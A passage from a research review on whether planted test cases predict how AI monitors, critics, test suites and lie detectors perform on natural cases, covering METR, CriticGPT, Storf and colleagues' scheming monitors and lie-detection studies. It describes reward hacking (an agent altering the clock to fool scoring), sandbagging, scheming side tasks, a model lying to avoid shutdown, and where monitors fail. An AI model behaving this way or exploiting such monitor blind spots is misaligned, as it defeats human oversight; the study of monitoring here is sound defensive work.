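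They trained two versions of each model. The first was trained only on correct working. In the second version's training data, a fifth of the examples contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training taught the model to produce the announcement and the correction, but not the error. To test the second version, they gave it working that stopped right after the first error and checked whether its next step was the announcement. The error came either from the generator or from the first version's natural mistakes.

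| Model and task | Natural errors the generator could reproduce | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3, multiplication | 99% | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 95% | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | not measured | 94% | 8% |

The first column is a weak standard because it counts an error as covered even if the generator produces it only once in 10,000 attempts. Such an error might hardly ever appear in the model's training.

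How often the generator produces each error may matter more. The generator gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in 70% of Qwen2.5's cases but only 30% of gemma-3's, and Qwen2.5 recognised far more of its natural errors. Two models are too few to establish the pattern, and these two differ in other ways. Qwen2.5 is a specialised mathematics model that solved 92% of the multiplication problems without training on errors.

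Frequency doesn't settle the matter either, because the coverage test started the generator at the exact step where the natural error had occurred, whereas in training the generator chose steps at random. Suppose a model tends to drop the carry in long additions with many nines. A random generator will mostly plant dropped carries in additions the model usually gets right, where the wrong line conflicts with what the model would have written. The model can learn to flag that conflict. When it drops a carry unprompted, there may be no conflict to detect, because the wrong line is the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

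The models' behaviour after recognising an error fits this explanation. When a model flagged a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model still gives its original step the highest probability, and they found the same behaviour when they made its output more random.

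A different model might not share these blind spots, so the results apply most directly to monitors that check text from the same model or a closely related one. The results also come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, working on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. For Sudoku, nobody knows how much of the fall from 94% to 8% came from errors that the generator never produced. Wu and colleagues also did not penalise models for reporting mistakes in correct working, so they give recognition rates without a false positive rate.

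They also tried prompting language models to write more realistic errors. The output often included an admission of the mistake, or the mistake looked unnatural. METR had to edit similar admissions out of its instructed sabotage runs.

### When the planted cases are harder

Planted cases can also be harder to detect than natural ones. In Andrews (2005), this seemed to be true of faults that people had seeded by hand, while faults from automatic mutation tools resembled real ones. The evidence was thin, since only one of the eight programs had real faults. But the finding is plausible, because people who plant bugs often try to make them subtle.

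In a more recent example, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that comments on problems in code. To make the planted cases, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and described each bug as though they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI gave them access to a critic and asked them to check that it missed each new bug at least once in three attempts. The natural cases were bugs in ChatGPT's answers that a human rater had already caught and described.

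The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, partly because of how the contractors made them and partly because the natural bugs were ones that raters had already caught. The natural cases therefore probably make ChatGPT's code look easier to review than it is.

For most of the project, McAleese and colleagues mainly measured the share of planted bugs that a critic's comments mentioned. A critic trained by reinforcement learning, which uses scores given to the model's output, did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. They report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT.

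The planted bugs don't explain all of that. The critic had also become more cautious and made fewer false claims, and OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train ChatGPT. The critic had higher precision and recall on the natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with similar training resources. In automated grading by GPT-4, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. So planted bugs were good training material, even though the score on them exaggerated the critic's advantage over ChatGPT.

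The size of the exaggeration is hard to state because the two scores measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The team scored planted bugs by whether the critic mentioned one particular bug, and natural bugs by whether it missed any clear and severe problem.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for signs of planting, much as theory suggests, by training classifiers to tell edited code from the original. Small models did poorly, which makes crude artefacts unlikely. Larger models did better, but that doesn't show that they had found subtler artefacts. The edited code contained a bug that the original lacked, so a classifier could succeed just by finding the bug.

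Another test used natural errors that the first reviewer had missed. The critic commented on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. Where it reported a problem, people looked again, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second reviewer working without the critic gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. This shows the critic could find natural errors beyond the easy ones in the main test. The test doesn't measure the critic's sensitivity, because nobody counted the errors it missed.

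METR's monitors also scored higher on natural cases than on planted ones. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the natural reward hacking and 78% of the instructed sandbagging. This comparison is much less informative because the two sets differ in behaviour as well as origin, and we can't tell from the scores which difference explains the gap.

Reward hacking and sandbagging seem to leave different evidence. A model that hacks a task usually has to do it in its code, but a sandbagging model may reveal its intention only in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning from the monitors, their scores fell for sandbagging but hardly changed for reward hacking, though few of the reward hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide. All the instructed sandbagging runs also came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the whole dataset covers 21 models.

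METR couldn't easily have made a cleaner comparison, because instructing models to hack rewards "did not work very well" and it had no natural cases of serious sandbagging. It did have 32 uninstructed runs in which a model gave up with ample resources left. Scoring monitors on those and on instructed runs of the same kind would be a fairer comparison, although a model can give up for innocent reasons.

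Both of METR's figures may overstate how well the monitors work. METR warns that the instructed examples are often obvious and that models might be able to sabotage tasks more subtly. It found the natural examples by looking into anomalous scores, searching transcripts for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having a model classify some runs. All three methods would probably have missed a subtle hack with an ordinary score. However, METR hadn't repeatedly reworded the monitors' prompt to improve their results, so tuning is unlikely to have inflated the figures much.

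The monitors also missed obvious cases. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scoring software would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero and described the agent's work as valid optimisation. METR concludes that a strong result on this dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

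### Test suites that catch mutants and real faults

Software testing has better evidence on natural cases than most fields, because version histories record old faults and their fixes. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs and compared them with 230,000 mutants, which are small changes that mutation testing makes automatically. The detector was a test suite.

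The study began with pairs of test suites written by the programs' developers. The suites in each pair differed by one test, which exposed a real fault that the other tests missed. If mutants are a fair substitute for real faults, the suite with the extra test should also detect more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults, which is evidence for the coupling hypothesis as applied to real faults.

Some of that agreement arises because a test that runs code no earlier test had reached will usually kill some mutants there, whatever it checks. In 258 of the 480 pairs, the extra test reached no new code, and it increased the number of mutants killed in 59% of them. The average gain was only two mutants, so most mutants had nothing to do with the fault in question.

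Just and colleagues then had automatic tools generate 35,141 more suites. For each fault, they compared suites that exposed it with suites that didn't, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The probability that the suite exposing the fault had the higher mutation score, averaged within each program, was between 0.66 and 0.81. This probability works like an AUROC for ranking suites by mutation score. Mutation score was a useful but far from reliable guide to which suite would catch a real fault, and a better guide than the amount of code a suite ran.

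Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a larger suite will both kill more mutants and find more faults because it has more tests. They drew random suites from a large pool of tests for Java and C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of equal size. Only about 1% of mutants were caught by largely the same tests as the real fault.

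Yet Papadakis and colleagues also found mutants useful. Test suites in the top 10% by mutation score detected real faults more often than random suites of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java programs and 46 for the C programs. For 40% of the Java faults, however, the improvement was not statistically significant.

In a reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a group that included Just, argue that the random sampling had produced many of the weak correlations. For one of the faults, 42% of the tests in the pool exposed it, so practically every random suite caught it. A correlation needs both hits and misses. In their reanalysis the correlation for that fault was zero at every fixed size, but because there were practically no misses, it is not evidence about whether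 mutants resemble the fault. They also point out that developers write tests to exercise some behaviour, with the size of the suite as a by-product, rather than choosing a number of tests and then picking them at random.

Chen and colleagues instead built suites by adding a test only if it achieved something new, such as running new code or killing another mutant. Choosing tests by the code they ran was at least as effective as choosing them by the mutants they killed, until the suite ran all the code that the available tests could reach. After that, switching to mutants worked best. The researchers also shrank suites that caught a real fault. When they kept just enough tests to kill the same mutants, most of the smaller suites still caught the fault. When they kept just enough to run the same code, the suites lost much of their ability to catch it.

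This answers much of the objection about size, but only for some uses of mutants. All three studies support using mutants to choose better tests, though none shows that a suite that kills 80% of mutants will catch 80% of real faults.

### What carries over to natural cases

Mutants failed to represent particular kinds of faults. Just and colleagues found that for 95 of their 357 faults, the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. They judged that better mutation tools could produce suitable mutants for 32 of these, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type, but saw no practical way to do so for the other 63. Of those 63, the largest group was 37 wrong algorithms that the developers had to modify or rewrite, and another seven were fixed by deleting code that shouldn't have been there.

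Numerical errors were another difficult group. One program had to check whether either of two numbers was zero, so it multiplied them and tested whether the product was zero. Overflow can make the product zero even when neither number is. No standard mutation tool would turn the correct check into that one. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) similarly warns that mutants may over-represent simple arithmetic and logic bugs and under-represent faults in algorithms and data structures.

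Better coverage of fault types would help a test suite more than it would help a detector that reads code. A test suite runs the program, so if a planted fault and a real one change the output in the same way, a test that catches one will catch the other. He and colleagues' detector judged each function by how it looked, so it wasn't enough that a generator could have made the same type of bug. Wu and colleagues' models had the further problem of checking for mistakes they tended to make themselves. In both cases, realistic errors in unrealistic places did not prepare the detectors well for natural errors.

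Planted cases also seem to be better at ranking detectors than at predicting how many natural cases each will catch. Even the ranking can fail after tuning, as the comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT shows. Just and colleagues' data contain a milder example, in which aiming test suites at mutants improved detection of real faults only slightly. One of their tools, EvoSuite, generated some suites to kill mutants and others to run every branch of the code. Of the suites aimed at killing mutants under the strictest definition, 24% exposed the real fault, compared with 21% of those aimed at branches, though the mutant suites had about eight times as many tests on average.

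Results also vary with the faults and mutation tools researchers choose. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, using 31 types of mutation. About a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. The second share is lower than the 73% Just and colleagues found, although the two studies defined coupling differently.

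Evidence from ordinary programs may not apply to neural networks, where a fault can lie in the training procedure or the structure of the model. Researchers use mutants for neural networks too, partly because real faults are hard to reproduce. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), an earlier team reproduced only 52% of the faults in curated datasets, and nobody had systematically checked whether the mutants resembled real faults.

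## Experiments that vary how hard a detector is tuned

Some researchers tune a detector on planted cases lightly, then more, then heavily, and score each version on both planted cases and a separate, more realistic test set. This helps show how much of the gap between the two scores tuning caused. A paired test can't show this because it scores a detector only once, after its developers have tuned it. If heavier tuning teaches the detector something general, both scores should rise, but if the detector mostly learns patterns specific to the generator, only the planted score should.

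Storf and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this kind, on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. A little tuning improved the monitors a great deal, but heavier tuning mostly added nothing.

### Two generators and a more realistic test

The monitors gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They received the user's messages, the agent's commands and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning.

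The planted transcripts came from two generators, 1,000 from each. In STRIDE, one language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes an entire transcript in a single response, including made-up command output. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, rates the transcript's realism out of 10 and explains the rating. If the rating is below 7, the first model rewrites the transcript using those comments, and most transcripts pass within three or four attempts. In an early version, the second model sometimes rated the misconduct itself as unrealistic, so the first model removed it, which left a "positive" transcript with no misconduct in it. Storf and colleagues fixed this by telling the models to ignore the misconduct when assessing realism.

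In Gloom, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the agent, which has a secret goal in the positive cases, and another copy simulates the computer by making up the output of each command. Gloom's transcripts are nearly five times as long as STRIDE's, and the misconduct is more often spread over many steps.

For the test set, agents ran real code in ControlArena, a collection of sandboxed environments. The 7,500 transcripts cover three agent models and five environments, from shell scripting to office and banking tasks. In the positive runs, the agent received a harmful side task along with its main one. A program checked at the end whether the agent had completed the side task, so the labels didn't depend on a model's classifications.

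These positives are still planted, because the agents were instructed to misbehave. A fall in score between the synthetic transcripts and this test is therefore mostly a family term, and the experiment provides little evidence about unprompted scheming. Storf and colleagues dropped about 49% of the runs with a side task because the agent hadn't completed it and they couldn't tell whether it had tried and failed or ignored the task. The scores therefore cover only completed misconduct. A deployed monitor would also encounter failed attempts, which could be easier to spot if the agent was clumsy, or harder if it left little trace.

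### Partial AUROC

Ordinary AUROC covers all false positive rates, including rates of 50% or 90%, which would produce too many false alarms for people to review. *Partial AUROC*, as Storf and colleagues use it, covers only false positive rates from 0 to 20%. It is the area under that part of the ROC curve, divided by 0.2 so that a perfect detector scores 1. This equals the average share of positives the detector catches as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 20%. A detector that guesses at random catches 5% of positives at a false positive rate of 5%, and 20% at a rate of 20%, so it averages 10% and scores 0.1.

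A 20% limit on the false positive rate is still high. Suppose a detector catches nothing at rates below 1% and 90% of positives at every higher rate. It would score 0.9 × 0.19 / 0.2 = 0.855, about the same as the monitors in this study. But it would be useless to a company that could tolerate a false alarm on only one benign run in a thousand.

### From one sentence to fine-tuning

With no tuning at all, the simplest prompt, a one-sentence request for a score, reached 0.735 on the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

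The lightest tuning consisted of choosing among 15 prompts, 12 written by language models and three by hand. Storf and colleagues tried each prompt with three models and kept the combination that did best on the planted transcripts. The winner on Gloom scored 0.853 on the test, and the winner on STRIDE scored 0.866. An appendix gives the two winning prompts slightly higher scores, 0.863 and 0.889, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 shouldn't be given much weight.

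The planted cases were more useful for ruling out bad prompts than for telling good ones apart. On STRIDE, the worst, median and best prompts ranked in the same order on the test. On Gloom, the best prompt did slightly worse on the test than the median one, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The next step was human refinement, the cycle of studying errors and rewording the prompt. When it started from the winning prompt on Gloom, refinement slightly raised the score on planted transcripts but not the test score. Each fix also brought new errors. Storf and colleagues say this happens because a line added to fix errors on a few transcripts, such as one about file deletions, can make the monitor more suspicious of every transcript.

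They then tried two automated optimisers. GEPA has a language model diagnose the monitor's errors and rewrite the prompt, and MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. Neither significantly improved on the chosen prompts, and in some cases the test score fell. The optimisers may have been at a disadvantage because they counted right and wrong answers at a fixed threshold instead of maximising partial AUROC. That can't fully explain the result, because human refinement selected on partial AUROC and also stalled on Gloom.

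One of GEPA's prompts offers a clue to what went wrong. It lists 13 numbered warning signs and gives separate advice on content moderation, resource allocation, network security and recruitment. The prompt reads like notes on particular planted scenarios, and most of it has little to do with the test environments.

Two results go against the general pattern. On STRIDE, human refinement produced a statistically significant improvement over the best of the 15 prompts. Storf and colleagues treat this as an isolated exception but allow that STRIDE may tolerate more tuning than Gloom before overfitting starts. On Gloom, human refinement that started from the one-sentence prompt instead of the winning one raised the test score from 0.735 to 0.895. That is the highest of the study's many test scores, so some of its lead may be luck. Still, the refined prompt was under 100 words long and did at least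 as well as anything the lighter method found. The study therefore shows only that careful refinement rarely helps a prompt that is already good, not that it is harmful.

The heaviest dose was fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Companies that offer fine-tuning of the leading models screen the training data, and their screening rejected transcripts about scheming. Storf and colleagues therefore used an open model, Kimi K2.6, and trained it on all 2,000 planted transcripts. They repeated the lighter methods on the same model for comparison. The partial AUROCs in each test environment were:

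| Environment | Untuned | Best of 15 prompts | Human refinement | GEPA | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| AgentDojo | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| RogueEval | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.655 | 0.737 |
| SHADE-Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.826 |

Choosing a prompt raised the overall score by 0.19. Fine-tuning reached 0.907, statistically indistinguishable from the chosen prompt's score. The heavier methods mostly shifted errors from one test set to another. GEPA, for example, scored nine points lower than the chosen prompt on RogueEval and five points higher on SHADE-Arena. These scores aren't comparable with those of the other monitors, because Kimi's test left out transcripts longer than 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which excluded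 45% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts.

This was a small pilot, and Storf and colleagues regard it as a lower limit on what fine-tuning can do. They trained the model to answer 1 for every benign transcript and 10 for every scheming one. When each training step changed the model a lot, its performance on held-out planted transcripts peaked within about 20 steps and then fell sharply. By step 80 of the most aggressive run, about 87% of its answers were 1 or 10. A monitor that uses only two scores can't rank transcripts that share a score, and partial AUROC depends on ranking. In an earlier check on planted cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.27 when it answered yes or no and 0.91 when it used the ten-point scale.

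### Tuning on cases like the test set

If artificial transcripts were holding the monitors back, tuning on transcripts from the sandboxes should have produced a better monitor. Storf and colleagues tried this with 1,000 ControlArena transcripts that they kept out of the test. They chose among prompts and models as before, then did one round of human refinement. The resulting monitor scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83). They call this comparable to the best monitors tuned on planted transcripts, but those scored higher, at 0.853 and 0.866.

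The comparison is rough because the 1,000 transcripts covered only some of the five environments, and the monitor had one round of refinement where others had up to three. Still, more realistic data didn't raise the ceiling, so artificial data is probably not the only cause. The two generators also produce very different transcripts, yet monitors tuned on either set levelled off at similar scores.

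The limit may come from how little a monitor can infer from an agent's actions without seeing the agent's reasoning. It may also come from prompting, since a new instruction affects every judgement at once, though the fine-tuning pilot gives some evidence against this second explanation.

A monitor may score much lower on a realistic test than on planted cases simply because the realistic test is harder, so the gap alone doesn't show that the monitor has learned patterns specific to the generator. Better evidence of over-tuning is a realistic test score that stalls or falls while the score on planted cases is still rising.

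### When the filter shares the monitor's blind spots

Language models told to write examples of misconduct sometimes fail to, so developers usually have another model screen the planted cases and discard the failures. But this filter does nearly the same job as the monitor. If the two are similar models with the same information, the filter will also discard valid cases that it doesn't detect, many of which the monitor would have missed too.

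Suppose a generator writes 1,000 genuine positives, of which the monitor would catch 700. The filter wrongly rejects half of the 300 that the monitor would miss, but only 5% of the 700 it would catch. That leaves 815 positives, of which the monitor catches 665. The filter has raised the recovery rate from 70% to 82% before any tuning. Later tuning can't fix the monitor's blind spot, because the filter has removed many of the transcripts that would have revealed it.

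Storf and colleagues recognised this problem and gave their filters a description of the intended misconduct, which the monitor doesn't get. The filter only has to confirm that the transcript shows this misconduct, which is much easier than discovering it from scratch, so it should keep many subtle cases. The description won't help if the model still can't follow how the misconduct works after reading it. In Gloom, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent and the computer, judged the transcripts, and was the main monitor, so any such weakness could affect every stage.

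Using a filter from another developer should reduce the problem but probably not eliminate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. It also finds that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same for more capable models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge, even across vendors. None of these studies tested filters for planted cases, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The ControlArena labels avoid the problem because a program, not a model, decided which side tasks had succeeded.

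### What makes a dose too heavy

The heavier tuning methods change more of the detector and also extract more detail from each case. Studies in other fields help to separate the effects of these two differences.

More planted cases can keep improving a detector if they keep adding something new. *MiraGe* (2025) describes a detector of AI-generated images whose accuracy rose sharply as its training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, then levelled off or dipped slightly by 200,000. All the fake images came from one generator, and after a while additional ones repeated the same traces. In *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased their training set from 100 to 100,000 simulated images of molecules and also enlarged their network. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall,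 rose from 0.52 to 0.92 on a test set of only ten real microscope images. Their simulator varied how the molecules were arranged and took its textures from real images of other molecules. Performance fell substantially without those textures.

The share of artificial cases in the training data also affects accuracy. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), accuracy generally fell once synthetic images made up more than 25–50% of the training set. The size of the drop depended heavily on the generator. Detectors trained only on synthetic images scored 30.0 out of 100 with one generator and 54.9 with another.

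Another factor is how much of the detector the tuning can change. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, studied detectors of AI-written text. A simple classifier on top of an unchanged language model, fitted to about 25 examples of each class, had an AUROC of 0.893 on text from generators it hadn't seen, while a model fully fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples scored 0.831. The choice of examples may explain much of this difference, because full fine-tuning did better on four of five architectures when both methods used the same data. Heavy fine-tuning can still make a detector worse. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), training on 153,581 cases raised a monitor's miss rate on an unseen type of misconduct from 49% to 70%.

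The evidence on automated prompt optimisation is mixed even outside detection. *MAGE* (2026) reports that GEPA, given 30 training examples, produced prompts that scored 34.0% on a test where the original prompt scored 62.4%. It attributes the drop to clusters of similar failures, which pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. But in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA raised an agent's score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test tasks that shared no topics with the tuning tasks. The validation set had only 24 tasks, so a small validation set doesn't always prevent a gain. The gain on those 24 tasks was larger than the gain on the test, which the study attributes mainly to luck in selecting on a small set with a noisy judge.

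Planted test cases have worked better for choosing among finished detectors. *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) used synthetic defects to pick an inspection model for each category of product. On average, the chosen model's AUROC was 0.016 below that of the best available model for the category. The best single model across all categories fell short by 0.029, even though the researchers had picked it using real test data. Most of the benefit came from mild defects, since obvious ones did little to separate the models. The selected models did worse than the single model at locating defects within an image.

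### Early stopping

The obvious countermeasure is to stop tuning before the detector gets worse on realistic cases. Machine-learning engineers call this *early stopping* and have long used it when training on synthetic images. In *Automated Synthetic-to-Real Generalization*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) took networks trained on real photographs and trained them further on computer-generated pictures. Accuracy on real photographs was high after the first few passes through the data, then declined as the networks lost some of what they had learned from photographs. The usual remedy was to stop after a few passes and keep each training step small.

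It is hard to know when to stop tuning, because researchers can track real-world accuracy only if they have labelled real cases, which are usually scarce. *Real Face Foundation Representation Learning for Generalized Deepfake Detection* (2023) tested deepfake detectors every 50 training steps on types of manipulation they hadn't trained on. Two earlier detectors got worse soon after their peak, so a developer without labelled examples of the new manipulations could easily have stopped too late.

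A validation set of planted cases can reveal some over-tuning, as it did when the fine-tuned Kimi monitor collapsed. But because its cases come from the same generator as the training cases, it can't show when the detector is learning that generator's quirks. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove a general version of this. If the generator never produces some kinds of real case, and the detector is flexible enough, no measure computed from synthetic data can rule out complete failure on those cases. To demonstrate this, they trained an image classifier on correctly labelled synthetic pictures and deliberately mislabelled real ones. It misclassified 99.25% of the real pictures but at most 0.5% of the synthetic ones.

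Odunlami and colleagues stress that ordinary training would almost never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 different network architectures normally on synthetic images, the error rates on synthetic and real images were strongly correlated (r² up to 0.92). This is reassuring for a developer who compares many detectors once, but it is weaker evidence for one who has reworked a single detector 20 times against the same planted cases, because the 90 networks hadn't been through that process.

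A developer with no real cases can still fix the amount of tuning in advance. Storf and colleagues recommend collecting varied prompts from several language models and human experts, scoring them on planted cases, and keeping the best one without revising it. Choosing one of 45 combinations of prompt and model conveys at most 5.5 bits of information about the planted cases, far less than reading the errors and writing new rules. The candidate prompts also came from a definition of scheming rather than from the transcripts, so they are unlikely to describe a generator's quirks.

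An alternative is to limit how much tuning can change the detector. Chen, Yu and their co-authors penalised their network whenever its outputs on the synthetic pictures differed from the original network's. Accuracy on real photographs then kept improving with training, so they no longer needed to stop training early. Accuracy stayed between 58.5% and 60.1% when they varied the penalty's strength over a hundredfold range.

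Developers who refine prompts by hand have no such penalty, but they can watch the planted cases for the point at which each repair starts to cause new errors elsewhere. Stopping earlier, straight after choosing a prompt, would have meant losing the improvement that human refinement produced on STRIDE.

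## Tests that hold out whole families of planted cases

Planted cases from a new generator can show whether a detector has learned patterns specific to the generator used in tuning, as long as nobody has used the new cases to adjust the detector. A validation set from the original generator cannot show this. In a held-out-family test, the developer groups planted cases by the generator or recipe that produced them, tunes the detector on some groups and tests it once on the rest. The developer then starts again from the untuned detector with different groups held out, and repeats this until every group has been held out. Canale's ten later attack types and Storf and colleagues' sandboxes were held-out families, but neither test rotated which families were held out, so the results may depend heavily on that choice.

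Most developers instead shuffle all their cases together and set aside a random fifth for testing. Every family then appears in both the training and test sets, so a detector that has learned to recognise a family scores higher on the test.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran both tests on the same 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. About half were attacks meant to make a language model misbehave, and the rest were ordinary emails, questions and requests. The detector was a simple classifier that used a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Its AUROC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The gap was between 8 and 16.5 points when the activations came from three other language models.

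The results behind the average vary widely between datasets. In one collection of jailbreaks, accuracy was 94.5% when the detector had trained on other prompts from the collection and 69.1% when it hadn't. In another collection, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

The gap may exist partly because most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector that could recognise the dataset could label its prompts correctly. A second classifier, given the same activations, identified the right dataset 89% of the time. But Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed attacks with harmless prompts, and seven standard remedies changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

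### Lie detectors and unfamiliar lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) applied the protocol to lies told by language models. They built 12 settings that push a model to say something it apparently doesn't believe. In one, the model answers a factual question correctly, then gets the same question while playing a publicist with a client to protect. In another, a model playing chess is told it will be shut down if its rating goes too high, chooses a bad move and claims it was the best. In a third, a star marks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the model picks that option and justifies it without mentioning the star.

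The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and say whether the assistant had lied. Each run trained on about 5,000 examples covering half the lie types and tested on the other half.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types. The held-out figure shouldn't be compared with the starting score of 0.60, because some lie types are easier to detect than others even for an untuned model. Hopkins and colleagues report that on new types, the fine-tuned detector barely beat the same model with only a prompt. By that comparison, nearly all the improvement from tuning was specific to the types in the training set.

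Detectors did transfer between some types. Those trained on one form of sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion, worked reasonably well on other forms. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on the chess games. In both cases, the model understated its ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play, and almost no detector trained on other types could detect sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues infer that the detectors had learned each setting's surface features, because surface resemblance predicted transfer better than the team's own categories of lie did.

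If each family has different quirks but all of them share the lie, training on several families together should teach a detector to respond to the lie rather than the quirks. Hopkins and colleagues tried this and found no improvement on held-out families. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and it was limited to the families used for training. They combined only half of 12 settings, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from combining many more.

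The labels were a serious problem. The first set came from simple signals, such as a model changing its answer after a user expressed an opinion. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and this method counted every random change toward the user's opinion as a lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers, about a quarter of the labels changed, and for one form of sycophancy 46% did. A human annotator checked about ten examples in most categories and agreed with GPT-5 on 60% to 100% of them, depending on the category.

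Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect detector can reach. If 10% of the labels in a balanced test are wrong at random, a detector that identifies every lie correctly has an AUROC of 0.90. If the labeller makes systematic errors, a detector can learn them in the training families, which raises its score there, and then lose that advantage on types where the errors differ. Some of the gap between 0.95 and 0.75 may therefore come from the labelling.

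Larger models often did better without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, when prompted to say whether a transcript contained a lie, scored 0.98 to 0.99, but it was judging its own transcripts rather than Gemma's, so the data weren't identical. Models also judged better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked "did you lie?" One possible reason is that a model may not know why it gave an answer. The model that followed the star might be inventing a plausible explanation rather than knowingly lying.

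In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues found that detectors transferred poorly across lie types in Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained-in lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving, at the AI Security Institute, report in *Did you lie?* (2026) that two kinds of detector scored near chance in many Liars' Bench settings. They found a similar drop in their own tests, which used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that read a model's activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for. The same detectors scored 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to hide something.

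Cooney and colleagues also question whether earlier tests of this kind contained lies at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. The researchers surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly concealing. If a held-out family contains no real positives, a low score on it is not evidence against the detector.

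### A missed family or a stricter threshold

The 153,581 training cases in *AutoMonitor-Bench* covered safety violations and sycophancy, two broad kinds of misconduct that are easy to construct. None involved specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be checked. For example, a user might ask for a memo with academic references and mention that the checker won't verify them, and the model makes some up. Two experts had to agree that a response was gaming before it entered the test set.

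The table gives results for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, before and after fine-tuning on all the training data. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the other columns.

| Test family | In training? | Missed, before → after | False alarms, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, code | yes | 59% → 0% | 29% → 2% | 56.0% → 99.0% |
| Safety violations, questions | yes | 17% → 12% | 51% → 17% | 66.0% → 85.5% |
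| Sycophancy, questions | yes | 54% → 17% | 5% → 16% | 70.5% → 83.5% |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | yes | 62% → 17% | 6% → 25% | 66.0% → 79.0% |
| Specification gaming, code | no | 49% → 70% | 35% → 7% | 58.0% → 61.5% |
| Specification gaming, questions | no | 33% → 35% | 11% → 2% | 78.0% → 81.5% |

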